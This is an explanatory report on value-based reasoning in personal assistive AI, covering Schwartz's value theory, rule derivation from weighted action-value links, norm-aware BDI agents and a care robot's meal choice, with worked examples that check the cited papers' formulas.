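# Value-based reasoning in personal assistive AI: from a person's values to the help they are given

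## What an assistant that reasons about values has to do

A personal assistive system is a program or robot that helps one person with daily life. Some remind people to take their medicine or coach them towards a new habit, some serve meals to an older person at home, and the newest are language-model assistants that run errands on the web. Each has to decide what help to give, and the right help depends on what the person cares about. In value-based reasoning, the system keeps an explicit record of what matters to its user, such as health, independence or thrift, and uses that record to decide how to help.

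*What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018) gives the example of a small decision, whether to remind someone to take an umbrella. A hypothetical user, John, has back trouble and an app that helps him live more healthily. The app encourages him not to carry things he does not need, which usually includes an umbrella. Then it rains, and John gets wet and catches a cold.

An app that served John better would do four separate jobs. It would represent his values, including how much health matters to him compared with, say, being on time. It would link those values to actions, recording that an umbrella is a small burden on a bad back but protects against a cold when it rains. It would use both the values and the links to choose the support, which might be a reminder, advice to travel light, or silence. If John asked about the choice, it would explain it with reasons he could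 recognise as his own. Each job can fail separately. John's app represented his values correctly, since he did want to be healthy, but it failed because it linked umbrellas to health without considering the weather.

All of this assumes that the app knows what John values, but his behavior may not show it. If he leaves the umbrella at home, he may be sparing his back, he may dislike the look of it, or he may have forgotten it. Questionnaires and chats can also miss values that nobody asks about or mentions. Tielman and colleagues set aside the problem of finding out what he values and start from a record that somebody has already filled in.

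### Values, goals, preferences and norms

In *Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) compared ten definitions of "value" and found that theorists disagreed over whether a value is a belief, a principle or a conviction. They agreed much more that values guide behaviour by marking some actions or outcomes as desirable or important. The simplest of the ten definitions, from the design researcher Batya Friedman and her colleagues, is that a value is what a person or group considers important in life. A person's value priorities are how much each value matters to them relative to the others, expressed as weights or a ranking.

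A goal is narrower than a value. Morgan and Wyner, in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, summarize its usual meaning in this field as a state of affairs that someone wants to bring about. A preference ranks one option above another. A norm is an instruction to do or not do something in a given context. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, add the condition that enough people in a community follow the instruction and demand that others follow it.

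Getting a cup of coffee can involve a goal, a preference, a norm and a value. Wanting a coffee before the eleven o'clock meeting is a goal, which is met once the coffee arrives. Taking milk is a preference because, as Malle and colleagues point out, many people do it but do not demand it of each other. Queuing at the counter is a norm because people do demand it of each other. Thrift is a value. It may lead someone to use the free machine in the kitchen instead of going to the café, and it will still affect their later choices about lunch, heating and train tickets.

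The distinctions between preferences, values and norms are not always clear. In Morgan and Wyner's example, someone who prefers apples to oranges may do so because of the taste, in which case the preference only reflects something the person cares about more. Tielman and colleagues use "norm" to mean a rule for one person's own conduct, with no community involved (John must, may or must not take the umbrella). They derive these norms from that person's values by a fixed procedure.

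### The circle of values

Designers mostly take their list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Morgan and Wyner found many references to his theory in the work they reviewed and none to its main competitors. *Understanding values* (Schwartz, 2022) distinguishes ten basic values by the motive behind each. They are self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people around one) and universalism (concern for everybody, and for nature). Schwartz thinks these values are likely to be universal because they help people meet requirements everyone faces: bodily needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

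The ten values form a circle, so universalism, the last on the list, is next to self-direction, the first. Neighbouring values share part of their motive and tend to favour the same acts. For example, keeping to a familiar routine serves both security and conformity, which are close together. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict along two dimensions. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) opposes conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) opposes self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). Hedonism belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement.

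Competing values conflict within a single act, but Schwartz writes that people can and do pursue them through different acts, at different times and in different settings. A widow may keep the same pharmacist for thirty years and also spend her savings on a trek in Nepal. An assistant that flagged these choices as inconsistent would have misread her.

On this theory, people differ in the order of importance they give to values. Surveys in 82 countries support the common structure and also show large differences in individual priorities. A designer can therefore put the same labels in every copy of a program and get only the weights from the user. In Schwartz's survey, people rate items such as equality or pleasure as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 for something they oppose, through 0 for something unimportant, up to 7. The number of labels depends partly on how finely the values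 are divided. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, treats the circle of values as a continuum and divides it into 19.

An assistant may not be able to learn a person's values simply by asking. Schwartz holds that people are rarely conscious of how their values affect everyday decisions. They become aware of a value when an action would serve it but damage another one they cherish. John may never think of punctuality as something he values until going back for the umbrella would make him miss his bus.

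### Linking values to actions

An action promotes the values it serves and demotes the values it works against. Cycling to work, for example, promotes health and sustainability. An action-value link records this judgement, and Tielman and colleagues write it as a number, positive for promoting and negative for demoting. In John's case, the link between taking the umbrella and health is −1. Rain is a contextual factor, a circumstance that changes the link. They give it a weight of +3, so on a rainy day the link becomes −1 + 3 = +2. A contextual factor may change only some of an action's links. Snow, for example, makes cycling less healthy but doesn't change how sustainable it is.

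Their framework treats an action as having no effect on a value unless someone has recorded a link between them. This keeps the record short, but the program cannot then distinguish a harmless action from one its designers never considered.

The links measure how much an action affects a value, not how much the person cares about that value. Tielman and colleagues leave the second quantity out of their first version but note that a weighted sum could add it. Suppose it is raining, so the umbrella scores +2 for health, and fetching it from upstairs scores −1 for punctuality. If John cares equally about both, the total is +1 and the app should remind him. If punctuality matters three times as much to him, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the app should let him run for the bus.

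That sum assumes commensurability, which means that effects on different values can be measured on one common scale. It treats two units of health as worth a definite amount of lateness, though perhaps nobody, including John, could say how much. Tielman and colleagues call the assumption "not a trivial one" and adopt it because a program needs some way to compare actions.

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) compares outcomes differently, using a person's weight for a value as a standard to meet. Someone who puts a low weight on taste will drink even bad coffee, which someone who puts a high weight on it would reject. An outcome is acceptable if it meets the person's standard on every value separately, so there is no need to add taste to price. This makes the method rigid, because a cup that falls slightly short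 on taste is rejected however cheap it is. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that real judgements are less strict and describe more lenient versions as further work.

### Programs made of beliefs, goals and plans

Many hand-built designs in this area are BDI agents, programs that keep separate stores of beliefs, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have adopted). These terms name data structures and don't imply that the programs have minds. In an app that reminds John to take an umbrella, the belief might be that rain is forecast for nine, the desire that John stays healthy, and the intention to message him at half past eight. De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan surveyed the model in 2020, when it had been in use for about thirty years.

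Designers often draw such a program as a goal-plan tree, a diagram of the alternative plans for each goal and the steps within each plan. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives an example where the goal at the top is to get coffee and the three branches below it are ways to do so. The kitchen has free, low-quality coffee but requires a staff card. A colleague called Ann has a decent machine in her office, which is also free to use, but she has to be in. The shop has good coffee, but it costs money. Only one branch needs to succeed, so the top of the tree is an "or". Within the kitchen branch, the agent has to find a card, walk to the kitchen and fill the cup, in that order.

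Suppose Ann is out, and the agent has both a card and money. Two branches remain open, and the tree doesn't determine which to take. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, says that the programmer often decides this in advance, by listing the plans in a fixed order or building in a criterion such as saving time. Values let the choice depend on the user's priorities instead. If the designer marks the kitchen branch as promoting thrift and demoting pleasure, and the shop branch as the reverse, the agent can choose the branch that better fits those priorities. It can then cite that preference to explain its choice. Winikoff calls a reason of the form "I preferred this to that" a valuing, and distinguishes it from beliefs (Ann was out) and desires (coffee).

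### Why start from values

Cranefield and colleagues argue that a designer's rules will not cover every situation when one assistant handles many unrelated tasks, as a companion robot or a health coach does. Their example is a person who is trying to lose weight and has a birthday. Eating cake that day balances enjoyment and long-term health, but walking to the bakery instead of driving would be better still. The value of health applies to both the food and the transport, whereas a rule about cake would not help the assistant choose between walking and driving.

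They also argue that values are more stable than goals, citing evidence that people's values change little over a lifetime. People often choose their goals and norms based on their values, so a system that stored John's values could work out new rules when his circumstances changed, while one that stored only his current rules would need to be given new ones. Finally, they argue that because a few values can account for a wide variety of decisions, the user can form a simple picture of the system, predict what it will do and come to trust it. This is the least secure of the three claims, because when Winikoff tested explanations on people, he found no clear benefit from giving any.

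Cranefield and colleagues concede the main objections, that values are abstract, depend on context, and are hard to measure directly. Wealth includes more than money, but a program that has to track a user's wealth will probably just count money. Health is even harder to track because it can involve conflicting needs. John has a sore back and a cold, and on a wet morning the better choice for his back is the worse one for his cold.

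Both the advantages of reasoning with values and the objections to it come from how abstract values are. The word "health" specifies so little that it can guide decisions about both cake and transport, but this also means a program cannot act on it until someone has spelled out what counts as health in the case at hand. John's concern for his health may be stable all his life, but the links between health and his actions can change with the weather. Most of the practical work is therefore turning the abstract word into something a machine can check.

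### A formal model of values

Osman and d'Inverno offer a general way to take that step. They represent a value as a taxonomy, a branching diagram that runs from the general to the specific. Formally, it is a triple V = (N, E, I), where N is a set of nodes, E is a set of edges that connect concepts to more specific ones, and I is a function that gives nodes a number for their importance. Some nodes carry only a label, such as "fairness" or "reciprocity". Others are properties that a computer can test, and these can appear only at the ends of branches. A concept can have more than one parent, as "equal treatment" does with "equality" and "social justice".

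The running example is uHelp, an app through which people ask their social network for everyday favours. The designers first discussed it with an association of single parents in Barcelona, who took fairness to mean balanced give and take, so nobody should keep asking for help without ever offering any. A later community, of volunteers who support older people, found this unsuitable because its older members mostly ask for help and are meant to feel free to do so. This community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. A program with a single test for fairness would have failed one of these communities. The model therefore keeps one general taxonomy that contains both meanings and gives each community its own importance numbers. The volunteers' version sets the give-and-take properties to 0 and the even division of work to 0.9.

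Importance has to be coherent, which means that a parent's number must be an average of its children's. Osman and d'Inverno derive this from three requirements: the order of the children makes no difference, children of equal importance pass that same importance to the parent, and raising a child's importance never lowers the parent's. The rule lets a program work out missing numbers. For example, if a concept has importance 0.6 and one of its two children has 0.8, the other must have 0.4. The rule also makes some plausible taxonomies incoherent, such as that of a person who cares passionately about fairness but only mildly about each particular reading of it.

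To score how well a behaviour fits a taxonomy, the program multiplies the importance of each property by the degree to which the behaviour satisfies it, adds the products and divides by the number of properties. In the worked example, a community satisfies "give and take" to degree 0.5, with importance 1, and "even division" to degree 0.9, with importance 0.5. The alignment is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. Because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance, even perfect behaviour would score only 0.75 here. A score is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same taxonomy.

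In their example, Osman and d'Inverno say that members should not ask for more help than they offer, but their formula counts the property as satisfied when the ratio of requests to offers is greater than 1. Satisfaction rises with the ratio, so a member who asks constantly and hardly ever offers does best. Inverting the ratio would fix this. But a user who saw only the label "fairness" could not notice the error, because in their scheme engineers write the properties and the people concerned discuss the labels.

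Osman and d'Inverno use separate notation for the values a person holds and for what somebody else believes those values to be. This may be the most useful part of their model for a personal assistant, which only ever has beliefs about a person's values. They leave open where the assistant's numbers come from. Their procedure for building a taxonomy for a new context calls a function that returns the importance of each property, but they leave specifying that function to future work.

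### What the field has built

Morgan and Wyner's 2025 systematic review is the broadest review of this research. They searched three databases and the papers of two specialist workshops, found 399 items, and kept 57, all published since 2000 and most of them after 2015. They included only systems in which designers write the reasoning down explicitly, as logic or as optimisation, and excluded systems that learn behaviour from data, including language models.

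They classify 36 of the articles as representing values as named objects, typically with an ordering or weights to show which matter more. Twelve use functions that take an action or a possible future state and return a score, four use plain numbers, and a few articles fit more than one category. In another four, the values are only implicit. One of those four models how school places are allocated, with the aim of educational equality. Its program doesn't represent equality explicitly, but checks such things as whether a pupil has passed a grade threshold or has a disability. Such a system may well produce fair results, but it can't give equality as a reason when a parent asks about a decision.

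Sixteen articles deal with dialogue between parties. Their leading method is the value-based argumentation framework of the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon, in which each argument promotes some value and whether it prevails depends on how the audience ranks the values. Two people can then disagree without either making a logical error. Many articles use only some of Schwartz's values, which discards the relations of conflict and agreement that his circle is meant to show. Morgan and Wyner name two recent exceptions that use all ten values and those relations.

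The limitation Morgan and Wyner met most often in their review was complexity: comparing many possible actions against many values may take too long for a system that has to respond in real time. The second most common was doubt about whether a framework would work outside its own examples, which tend to be small. One article uses the example of a farmer who has to get seeds, a chicken and a dog across a river. The review doesn't give a figure for how many systems were tested with people. The form Morgan and Wyner filled in for each article recorded its scenarios and limitations, but not whether anyone had tried the system on users. They note that realistic scenarios and data may be lacking and that claims about usability are left for later work. Their own question also applies only after the relevant people have decided which values the system should have.

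## Turning values and circumstances into personal rules

John's app needed one rule for leaving the umbrella at home and another for taking it when it rains. Tielman and colleagues' 2018 framework produces such rules automatically. A designer supplies the actions, the links between actions and values, and the circumstances that change those links. The program then produces a list of personal norms, each a rule that one person must, may or must not do something.

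John can read a rule such as "take the umbrella when it rains" and object to it. He would find it hard to inspect or correct the app's reasoning if it had no rules and instead added up the numbers each time he reached for the door, then acted on the total. In a short follow-up, *Deriving norms from actions, values, and context*, Tielman, Jonker and Van Riemsdijk (2019) add that a user could rewrite a rule by hand and the program could check it against the others. They would not ask users to write all the rules, because they expect people to find this difficult and leave gaps. Neither paper reports a trial with users, so the case for the method rests on its logic and a few small examples.

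### An action and its parts

The framework arranges actions in a tree with two levels. The top level is an activity, such as preparing to drive, and the lower level contains two or more actions that form part of it. Some of these actions are necessary, such as finding the car keys, while others are optional, such as taking sunglasses. Pasotti, Jonker and van Riemsdijk had earlier described whole hierarchies of behaviour in this way, to capture how people think about their own actions, but two levels are enough to derive a rule.

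A contextual factor has four entries: the situation, the action, the value it affects, and a weight, the amount it adds or subtracts. John's is ⟨rain, taking the umbrella, health, +3⟩, which changes the umbrella's usual −1 for health to +2 on a wet day. The situation can be the weather, the time of day or year, the place, the people present, or anything else that the description of the action leaves out. If nobody has recorded a factor for a link between an action and a value, the program treats that link as constant.

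A finished rule has five entries: the kind of rule (obligation, permission or prohibition), the person, the activity at the top of the tree, the part the rule governs, and the set of circumstances in which it holds, which may be empty. Because the rule names the activity, a rule about sunglasses for driving does not apply when the same person packs for a swim.

### From totals to rules

The program first turns each necessary part into an unconditional obligation, regardless of how it affects the person's values. If John's back hurts when he climbs the stairs to fetch the car keys, the rule is still to find the keys. The pain doesn't count against driving either, because the procedure processes only one two-level tree at a time.

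For an optional part, the program adds up the action's links to all the values. A positive total gives an obligation, a negative total a prohibition, and a total of zero a permission. Taking the umbrella is linked to only one value and has a total of −1, so John's first rule is that he must not take it when he goes out.

The program then repeats the sum for every combination of circumstances, starting with each one alone and ending with all of them together. It adds a rule only when the total has a different sign from the total that produced an earlier, less specific rule. Rain changes the total from −1 to +2, so John gets a second rule that he must take the umbrella when it rains. If drizzle had a weight of +0.5, the total would stay negative and the program would add no rule. The 2019 paper describes the aim as avoiding redundancy. For example, someone who must always take route A doesn't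 need another rule to take it in the rain.

On a wet day, both of John's rules apply. The program follows the more specific one, whose circumstances include all of the other's and at least one more. Lawyers call this principle *lex specialis*. Because of it, the program doesn't need a separate rule for dry days and doesn't have to confirm that it isn't raining. The drawback is that the program treats a missing forecast as a dry day. If it can't reach the weather service, it follows the general rule and John leaves without his umbrella.

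### Preparing to drive

The longest example in the 2018 paper is about a driver with two values, punctuality and safety, and two circumstances, bright sun and running late. The numbers here are illustrative, chosen to produce the paper's five rules. Sunglasses score −1 for punctuality, because fetching them takes time, and +1 for safety. Bright sun adds 2 to the safety score. Running late subtracts another 1 from the punctuality score.

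1. Find the car keys. This part is necessary, so the program does no sum.
2. You may take sunglasses. The total is −1 + 1 = 0.
3. In bright sun, take sunglasses. The total is −1 + (1 + 2) = +2.
4. When running late, do not take sunglasses. The total is (−1 − 1) + 1 = −1.
5. In bright sun and running late, take sunglasses. The total is (−1 − 1) + (1 + 2) = +1.

The driver needs rule 5 even though it looks like a repeat of rule 3. When the driver is late on a bright morning, rules 3 and 4 both apply and contradict each other, and neither is more specific. Rule 5 covers both circumstances, so it overrides them. The procedure always supplies such a tiebreaker when the rules for two circumstances conflict. The sign of the total for both circumstances together can match at most one of the two rules, so the program adds a new one. The tiebreaker can be a permission. If bright sun added only 1 to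 safety, the total for the pair would be zero and the driver could choose.

This procedure judges each part separately, which would not work for alternatives. Two routes to the doctor might both have positive totals, but nobody can take both at once. The 2019 paper therefore adds a second procedure, which makes the route with the highest total an obligation and the others prohibitions. If several routes tie for the highest total, they become permissions. In the paper's example, route A normally scores +2 for safety, but late at night it drops by 5 to −3. Suppose route B scores +1 for efficiency at all hours. John must then take A by day and B late at night. Only the order of the totals matters, so if every route had a negative total, the least bad one would still be an obligation.

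### An error in the printed formula

The formula printed in the 2018 paper does not match this arithmetic, most likely because of a slip in the notation. It adds the number for a circumstance to each of the action's value links before summing them, so an action with five values counts the circumstance five times. That contradicts the paper's definition, in which each contextual factor affects one specified value, and its example of snow, which makes cycling less healthy but no less sustainable. The 2019 paper describes the total as the action's numbers plus the context's numbers, which counts each of them once.

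A program that followed the printed formula could still give the wrong advice. Suppose that taking a packed lunch to work scores +1 for health and +1 for thrift, and that a free lunch at the office lowers the thrift score by 1. Counting the free lunch once gives 1 + (1 − 1) = +1, so the person must still take the packed lunch. The printed formula subtracts the free lunch from both values, giving (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) = 0, which turns the obligation into a permission.

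Testing the formula on the paper's own examples would not reveal the problem. The umbrella example involves only one value, so nothing is counted twice. In the driving example, the total without any circumstances must be zero because rule 2 is a permission. Counting the circumstances twice therefore doubles each total without changing its sign (+4, −2 and +2 with the numbers above, instead of +2, −1 and +1). A programmer who copied the formula would get all five rules right and could reasonably conclude that the code worked.

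### Two drivers, two lists

The weighted sum that Tielman and colleagues suggest for value priorities can replace the plain total without changing the rest of the procedure. For each value, the program adds any contextual factors to the link and multiplies the result by the person's weight for that value. It then adds up the results.

Take two drivers with the same links as before. Ruth gives safety a weight of 2 and punctuality a weight of 1. Omar gives safety 1 and punctuality 3.

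| Circumstances | Equal weights | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, may take | +1, must take | −2, must not take |
| Bright sun | +2, must take | +5, must take | 0, may take |
| Running late | −1, must not take | 0, may take | −5, must not take |
| Both | +1, must take | +4, must take | −3, must not take |

Ruth's general rule is to take her sunglasses, but she may leave them behind when she is late, unless the sun is bright. Omar's general rule is to leave his behind, but he may take them in bright sun, unless he is late. If both were running late on a bright morning, the same app, using the same facts about sunglasses, would send Ruth back for hers and let Omar drive off without his.

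The permissions in the last two columns depend on totals of exactly zero. When running late, Ruth would have to take the sunglasses if her weight for safety were 2.1 and would be forbidden to if it were 1.9, yet nobody knows their own priorities that precisely. Exact zeros are common when weights are small whole numbers, but they would be rare with weights estimated from a questionnaire, so the list would contain almost no "may" rules. A designer could treat every total close to zero as a permission, but would then have to decide what counts as close.

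### What the totals assume

The weights still rely on commensurability, the assumption that effects on safety and punctuality fit on one scale. If a designer had scored safety out of ten and punctuality out of five, the safety numbers would double, and a driver who cared equally about both values would receive Ruth's rules. Choosing a scale can therefore have the same effect as choosing someone's priorities. A framework without weights still ranks the values, because it gives them all equal weight on whatever scale the designer used.

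Tielman and colleagues say in the 2019 paper that the numbers must also support ratios, so that +2 means twice the benefit of +1. They assume the system can get the information it needs, for instance by asking users about their habits. They hope further research will relax the assumption of a common scale. Other designs base the choice on how far each value has fallen short of what the person wants, or compare options without a common scale.

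Adding up contextual factors also assumes that each works independently of the others, which the 2019 paper acknowledges is not a trivial assumption. Suppose that strong wind lowers the umbrella's effect on health by 1, because it is awkward to hold. In wind and rain John's total is −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so he must take it. But a gale can turn the umbrella inside out, leaving him with no protection. The designer could fix this by adding "storm" as a further circumstance with a weight of −3, which brings the total to −2, but would have to think of that combination first.

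A rule records the sign of a total but not its size, so totals of +1 and +50 both produce an obligation. Tielman and colleagues notice this in their driving example, where ignoring the rule against sunglasses may make someone a minute late, but ignoring the rule about car keys means they don't arrive at all. The difference matters for the help they want to provide, such as the app imagined at the start of their 2018 paper, which phones the doctor only if the medicine someone forgot was crucial. A plain list of obligations does not show which ones are crucial.

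They suggest two remedies: attaching a sanction to each rule, or ranking the rules by how much the action promotes or demotes values. Ranking would be easy for the optional parts, because the program has already calculated their totals. But the necessary parts, including the car keys, never get a total, so the program would need another way to establish that they matter most.

### How the list grows

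Each circumstance can be present or absent, so with *n* circumstances the program has 2ⁿ combinations to check for every optional part. The driver's two circumstances make 4 combinations. Ten would make 1,024, and twenty would make more than a million.

To advise John this morning, though, the app needs only one sum, for this morning's circumstances. It has to go through the combinations only if it writes out all his rules in advance, and even then it can skip any circumstance that has no recorded effect on the action in question. A long list still defeats part of its purpose, because John can read and correct five rules about his umbrella but is unlikely to do the same for five hundred.

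### Society's norms beside the user's values

All of these rules concern John's own conduct and come from his own values. The framework can describe sending a text but not who receives it, so it cannot express that one person owes something to another. A designer could imitate a promise by adding loyalty as a value and giving the promised action +2. But a heavy weight on punctuality could then outweigh the promise, and the program would have no record of the person who could release John from it. Tielman and colleagues consider social norms a useful extension but think it makes sense to start with the individual, because a support app has to understand its user first.

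Even an app with one user needs to account for other people's rules. Suppose John visits his mother in a care home where visitors must wear masks. If his app has recorded only that masks are uncomfortable, the total for wearing one is negative, so the app's rule is that he must not wear one. The framework has no way to represent the care home's rule or the consequences of breaking it.

Jazon Szabo, Jose Such and Natalia Criado designed an agent that considers both society's norms and its user's values. They added an explicit record of values to an existing BDI agent that could reason about norms. The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI explains in *Paper by Jason Szabo on importance of values and norms* (2020) that norms are enforced rules and often protect a society's values.

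The existing agent was probably n-BDI, which Criado had developed with other colleagues. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues give a norm seven entries. For the care home, these would be the kind of rule (an obligation), what it requires (wearing a mask), whom it binds (visitors), when it starts (on entering), when it ends (on leaving), the sanction (staff turn the visitor away) and the reward (none). n-BDI has only obligations and prohibitions, because it treats everything else as permitted. Tielman and colleagues also need permissions, because a specific permission sometimes has to override a general obligation.

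The n-BDI program keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in separate compartments and adds two more, one for the norms in force and one for those that apply now. Each entry has a degree between 0 and 1, and "bridge rules" draw conclusions in one compartment from entries in another. In the running example, a firefighter must abandon a rescue when it becomes too risky. Three experts rate the importance of this norm at 0.75, 0.2 and 0.8. The program gives less weight to an expert who disagrees with the others, so its combined rating is 0.64 instead of the plain average of 0.58. The firefighter believes to degree 0.5 that the building is risky, so the norm applies to degree 0.32 (0.5 × 0.64).

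Further bridge rules determine whether the agent will obey the norm. If it will, the norm becomes one of its desires, and the agent weighs it against the desire to save the victims. The agent can therefore treat a norm as fairly important or only partly relevant, whereas a rule in Tielman and colleagues' framework either applies or does not.

Szabo, Such and Criado put values in a separate compartment, using some of Schwartz's ten. It records how far an outcome promotes a value separately from how far it demotes it, so one outcome can do both unless the designer rules this out. A winter walk might promote John's health through exercise and demote it by making his cough worse. A single number would show only the difference, so a walk with two large opposite effects would look the same as one with hardly any effect. The degrees of promotion and demotion are still numbers, but Szabo and his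 co-authors later worked on combining quantitative with qualitative reasoning about values, according to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI's *Paper by Jazon Szabo on 'Integrating Quantitative and Qualitative Reasoning'* (2022).

A record of values can also help an agent reason about norms. *Agents dealing with Norms and Regulations* (2022) gives the example of wearing face masks, a norm that people created to slow the spread of the coronavirus and that therefore promotes safety. An agent that connects the norm to this value could weigh the safety of the care home's residents against John's discomfort, provided that John cares about safety. If he does not, his values give him no reason to comply. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues describe values as internal motives and norms as external ones, and consider a social system to be in equilibrium when the two align.

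When norms and personal preferences conflict, the designer has to decide which comes first. Morgan and Wyner report an argument that norms may override personal preferences, because good social policy cannot let those preferences defeat the interests of society. They also note that the people who write norms can't foresee every situation, so an agent may need a way to refuse. *Engineering norm aware BDI agents* says that the agent should be able to break a norm knowingly and with an understanding of the consequences, to comply by changing its plan, perhaps by adding a step, or to choose a different plan for the same goal. If John is on his way to the care home without a mask, he could go in anyway, stop to buy one, or ask his mother to meet him in the garden. His app can recommend any of these, but John is the one who risks being sent away if he goes in without a mask.

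## Choosing a meal for an older person

Unlike John's umbrella rules, the choice of a meal depends on what happened on previous days. A pizza does less harm to someone who has eaten well all week than to someone who has been living on toast. In 2017, Cranefield and colleagues described a care agent, a program for a much simplified care robot that orders and serves a meal to an older person. The agent takes recent history into account by keeping a running level for each of the person's values.

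The robot has to choose a meal for a user, Vera. The options are toast, a frozen meal or a pizza. The pizza can come from a local firm within walking distance or from a multinational that is cheaper but less sustainable.

### The two trees

The robot represents what matters as a value tree. The robot's main purpose, supporting the user, is at the top. The next level has three of the broad groups from Schwartz's circle (self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), and the level below that has four concrete values (following the user's decision, her health, her wealth and sustainability). Each concrete value leads to a goal at the bottom of the tree: a meal that is desired, healthy, cheap or sustainable. The links mean "for the sake of", so the robot looks for a cheap meal for the sake of Vera's wealth. This kind of hierarchy comes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel, who uses it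 to turn values into design requirements.

A separate goal-plan tree shows the ways to feed Vera. It has three steps (choosing a meal, preparing it and eating it), and each step has alternative plans. Number labels on each plan show how much it raises or lowers a value. For the frozen meal, choosing it adds 10 to "desire" (the program's short name for following her decision), preparing it subtracts 7 from wealth and adds 15 to sustainability, and eating it adds 10 to health. The labels for each complete meal add up as follows.

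| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Multinational pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |

The program looks for the best complete route through the tree, rather than the best plan at each step, because the steps depend on each other. If it chooses a pizza for the pleasure, it can't then prepare toast to save money. To find the route, it translates the whole tree into constraints and passes them to a solver, a standard optimisation program. The robot then runs only the plans on that route. If the route fails, perhaps because the pizza shop is shut, the robot drops the solver's choices and recovers in the ordinary way for a BDI agent, so the substitute meal may not fit Vera's values.

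### Targets, levels and urgency

Every value *v* has a target, T(v), and a current level of satisfaction, S(v), on the same scale. A meal changes the levels by the amounts in the table. Each value also has a salience, sal(v, g), which is how much it matters for the goal *g* that the robot is working on. The solver looks for the route that makes this total as small as possible, using the levels as they would stand after the meal:

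Σ sal(v, g) × (max{T(v) − S(v), 0})²

The part in brackets is the shortfall, or how far a value is below its target. Once the value reaches its target, the shortfall is zero and further gains don't count.

Squaring gives more weight to improving a value that is far below its target. Suppose a meal could add 10 points either to a value that is 80 below its target or to one that is 20 below. The first gain would cut the total by 80² − 70² = 1,500 and the second by 20² − 10² = 300, so if the two values are equally salient, the first counts five times as much. Cranefield and colleagues allow other functions in place of the square, including ones with a threshold.

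Levels also decay with time, so a neglected value becomes urgent. The paper does not specify the rate but applies the same decay to all the concrete values. *Simulations with Values* (Heidari, Jensen and Dignum) gives a specific rule for simulated villagers. It treats each value as a water tank that holds up to 100 units and loses 5 at every time step. An action that serves a value adds (100 − importance) × a multiplier for the size of the action to its tank. With a multiplier of 1, a value of importance 80 gains 20 units, which drain away in 4 steps, while a value of importance 40 gains 60, which last for 12. The villagers therefore have to attend to the more important value three times as often.

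Even without decay, the care agent's choices change as the levels change. Suppose Vera starts with desire at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20, with every target at 100 and equal salience. The formula selects the frozen meal four evenings in a row. By then her health has risen to 90 and her wealth has fallen to 52, so on the fifth evening it selects toast.

### A pizza in uncertain weather

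The figures for local pizza are averages, because the robot has to plan before it knows the weather. If the weather is good, somebody can walk to the shop, which adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability. If it is bad, they have to drive, which adds 7 to sustainability and nothing to health. Eating the pizza takes 5 from health either way. The program gives good and bad weather a probability of 50% each, so the expected change is −3 in health and 8.5 in sustainability. Once the robot has checked the weather, it solves the rest of the problem again.

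The program averages the levels before squaring the shortfalls, so it doesn't account for risk. Suppose Vera's health is at 50 and an unfamiliar dish is equally likely to raise or lower it by 40. The average change is zero, so the dish gets a health score of 50² = 2,500, the same as a dish with no effect. Squaring the two outcomes before averaging would give (10² + 90²) / 2 = 4,100, and the robot would avoid the gamble. The order hardly matters for the pizza, since it changes a total of more than 9,500 by about 6. It would matter much more for a robot that chose between treatments.

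### The published example gives the wrong meal

Cranefield and colleagues work through an example with the starting levels above (110 for desire, 50 for health, 80 for wealth and 20 for sustainability), targets of 100 and equal salience. They report that the solver chose local pizza, but the paper's formula and labels give a different answer. The paper does not list the scores of the four meals, so those below were calculated for this report from its printed numbers. Desire stays above its target whatever Vera eats and adds nothing to any total.

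| Meal | Health | Wealth | Sustainability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 40² = 1,600 | 27² = 729 | 65² = 4,225 | 6,554 |
| Toast | 60² = 3,600 | 21² = 441 | 60² = 3,600 | 7,641 |
| Local pizza | 53² = 2,809 | 40² = 1,600 | 71.5² ≈ 5,112 | 9,521 |
| Multinational pizza | 55² = 3,025 | 30² = 900 | 85² = 7,225 | 11,150 |

The frozen meal has the lowest total, so Vera should get it. Local pizza comes third, and its total is even higher than the 9,300 that would result from no dinner at all. Changing the salience of the values can't put the pizza ahead of the frozen meal, because the frozen meal leaves health, wealth and sustainability all closer to their targets.

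The cause of the error isn't clear. The paper gives the effect of local pizza as (20, −3, −20, 8.5), which agrees with the labels, so the error is probably in the starting levels or in the code for the formula. The method does choose local pizza if the same four levels are assigned to different values. With desire at 20, health at 80, wealth at 110 and sustainability at 50, the pizza scores 5,951 and the frozen meal 6,225. The method should choose the pizza in this version, because Vera's wishes are the neglected value.

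Another of the paper's results is doubtful. The paper reports that multinational pizza becomes the best choice when wealth matters somewhat more than the other values and sustainability does not matter at all, because it saves money. This pizza is cheaper than local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still, by 3 points, and 15 points better for health, so extra concern for wealth should count against the pizza. The pizza can be the best choice only if desire matters much more than health. The remaining two results fit the labels. The frozen meal is best when all four values are equally important, and toast is best when wealth overrides everything else.

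The example shows how hard it is to spot a mistake in a decision based on a weighted total, even with only four meals and every label printed in a single diagram. Vera would see only the pizza, without the labels or the calculation. This is not an objection to the formula itself.

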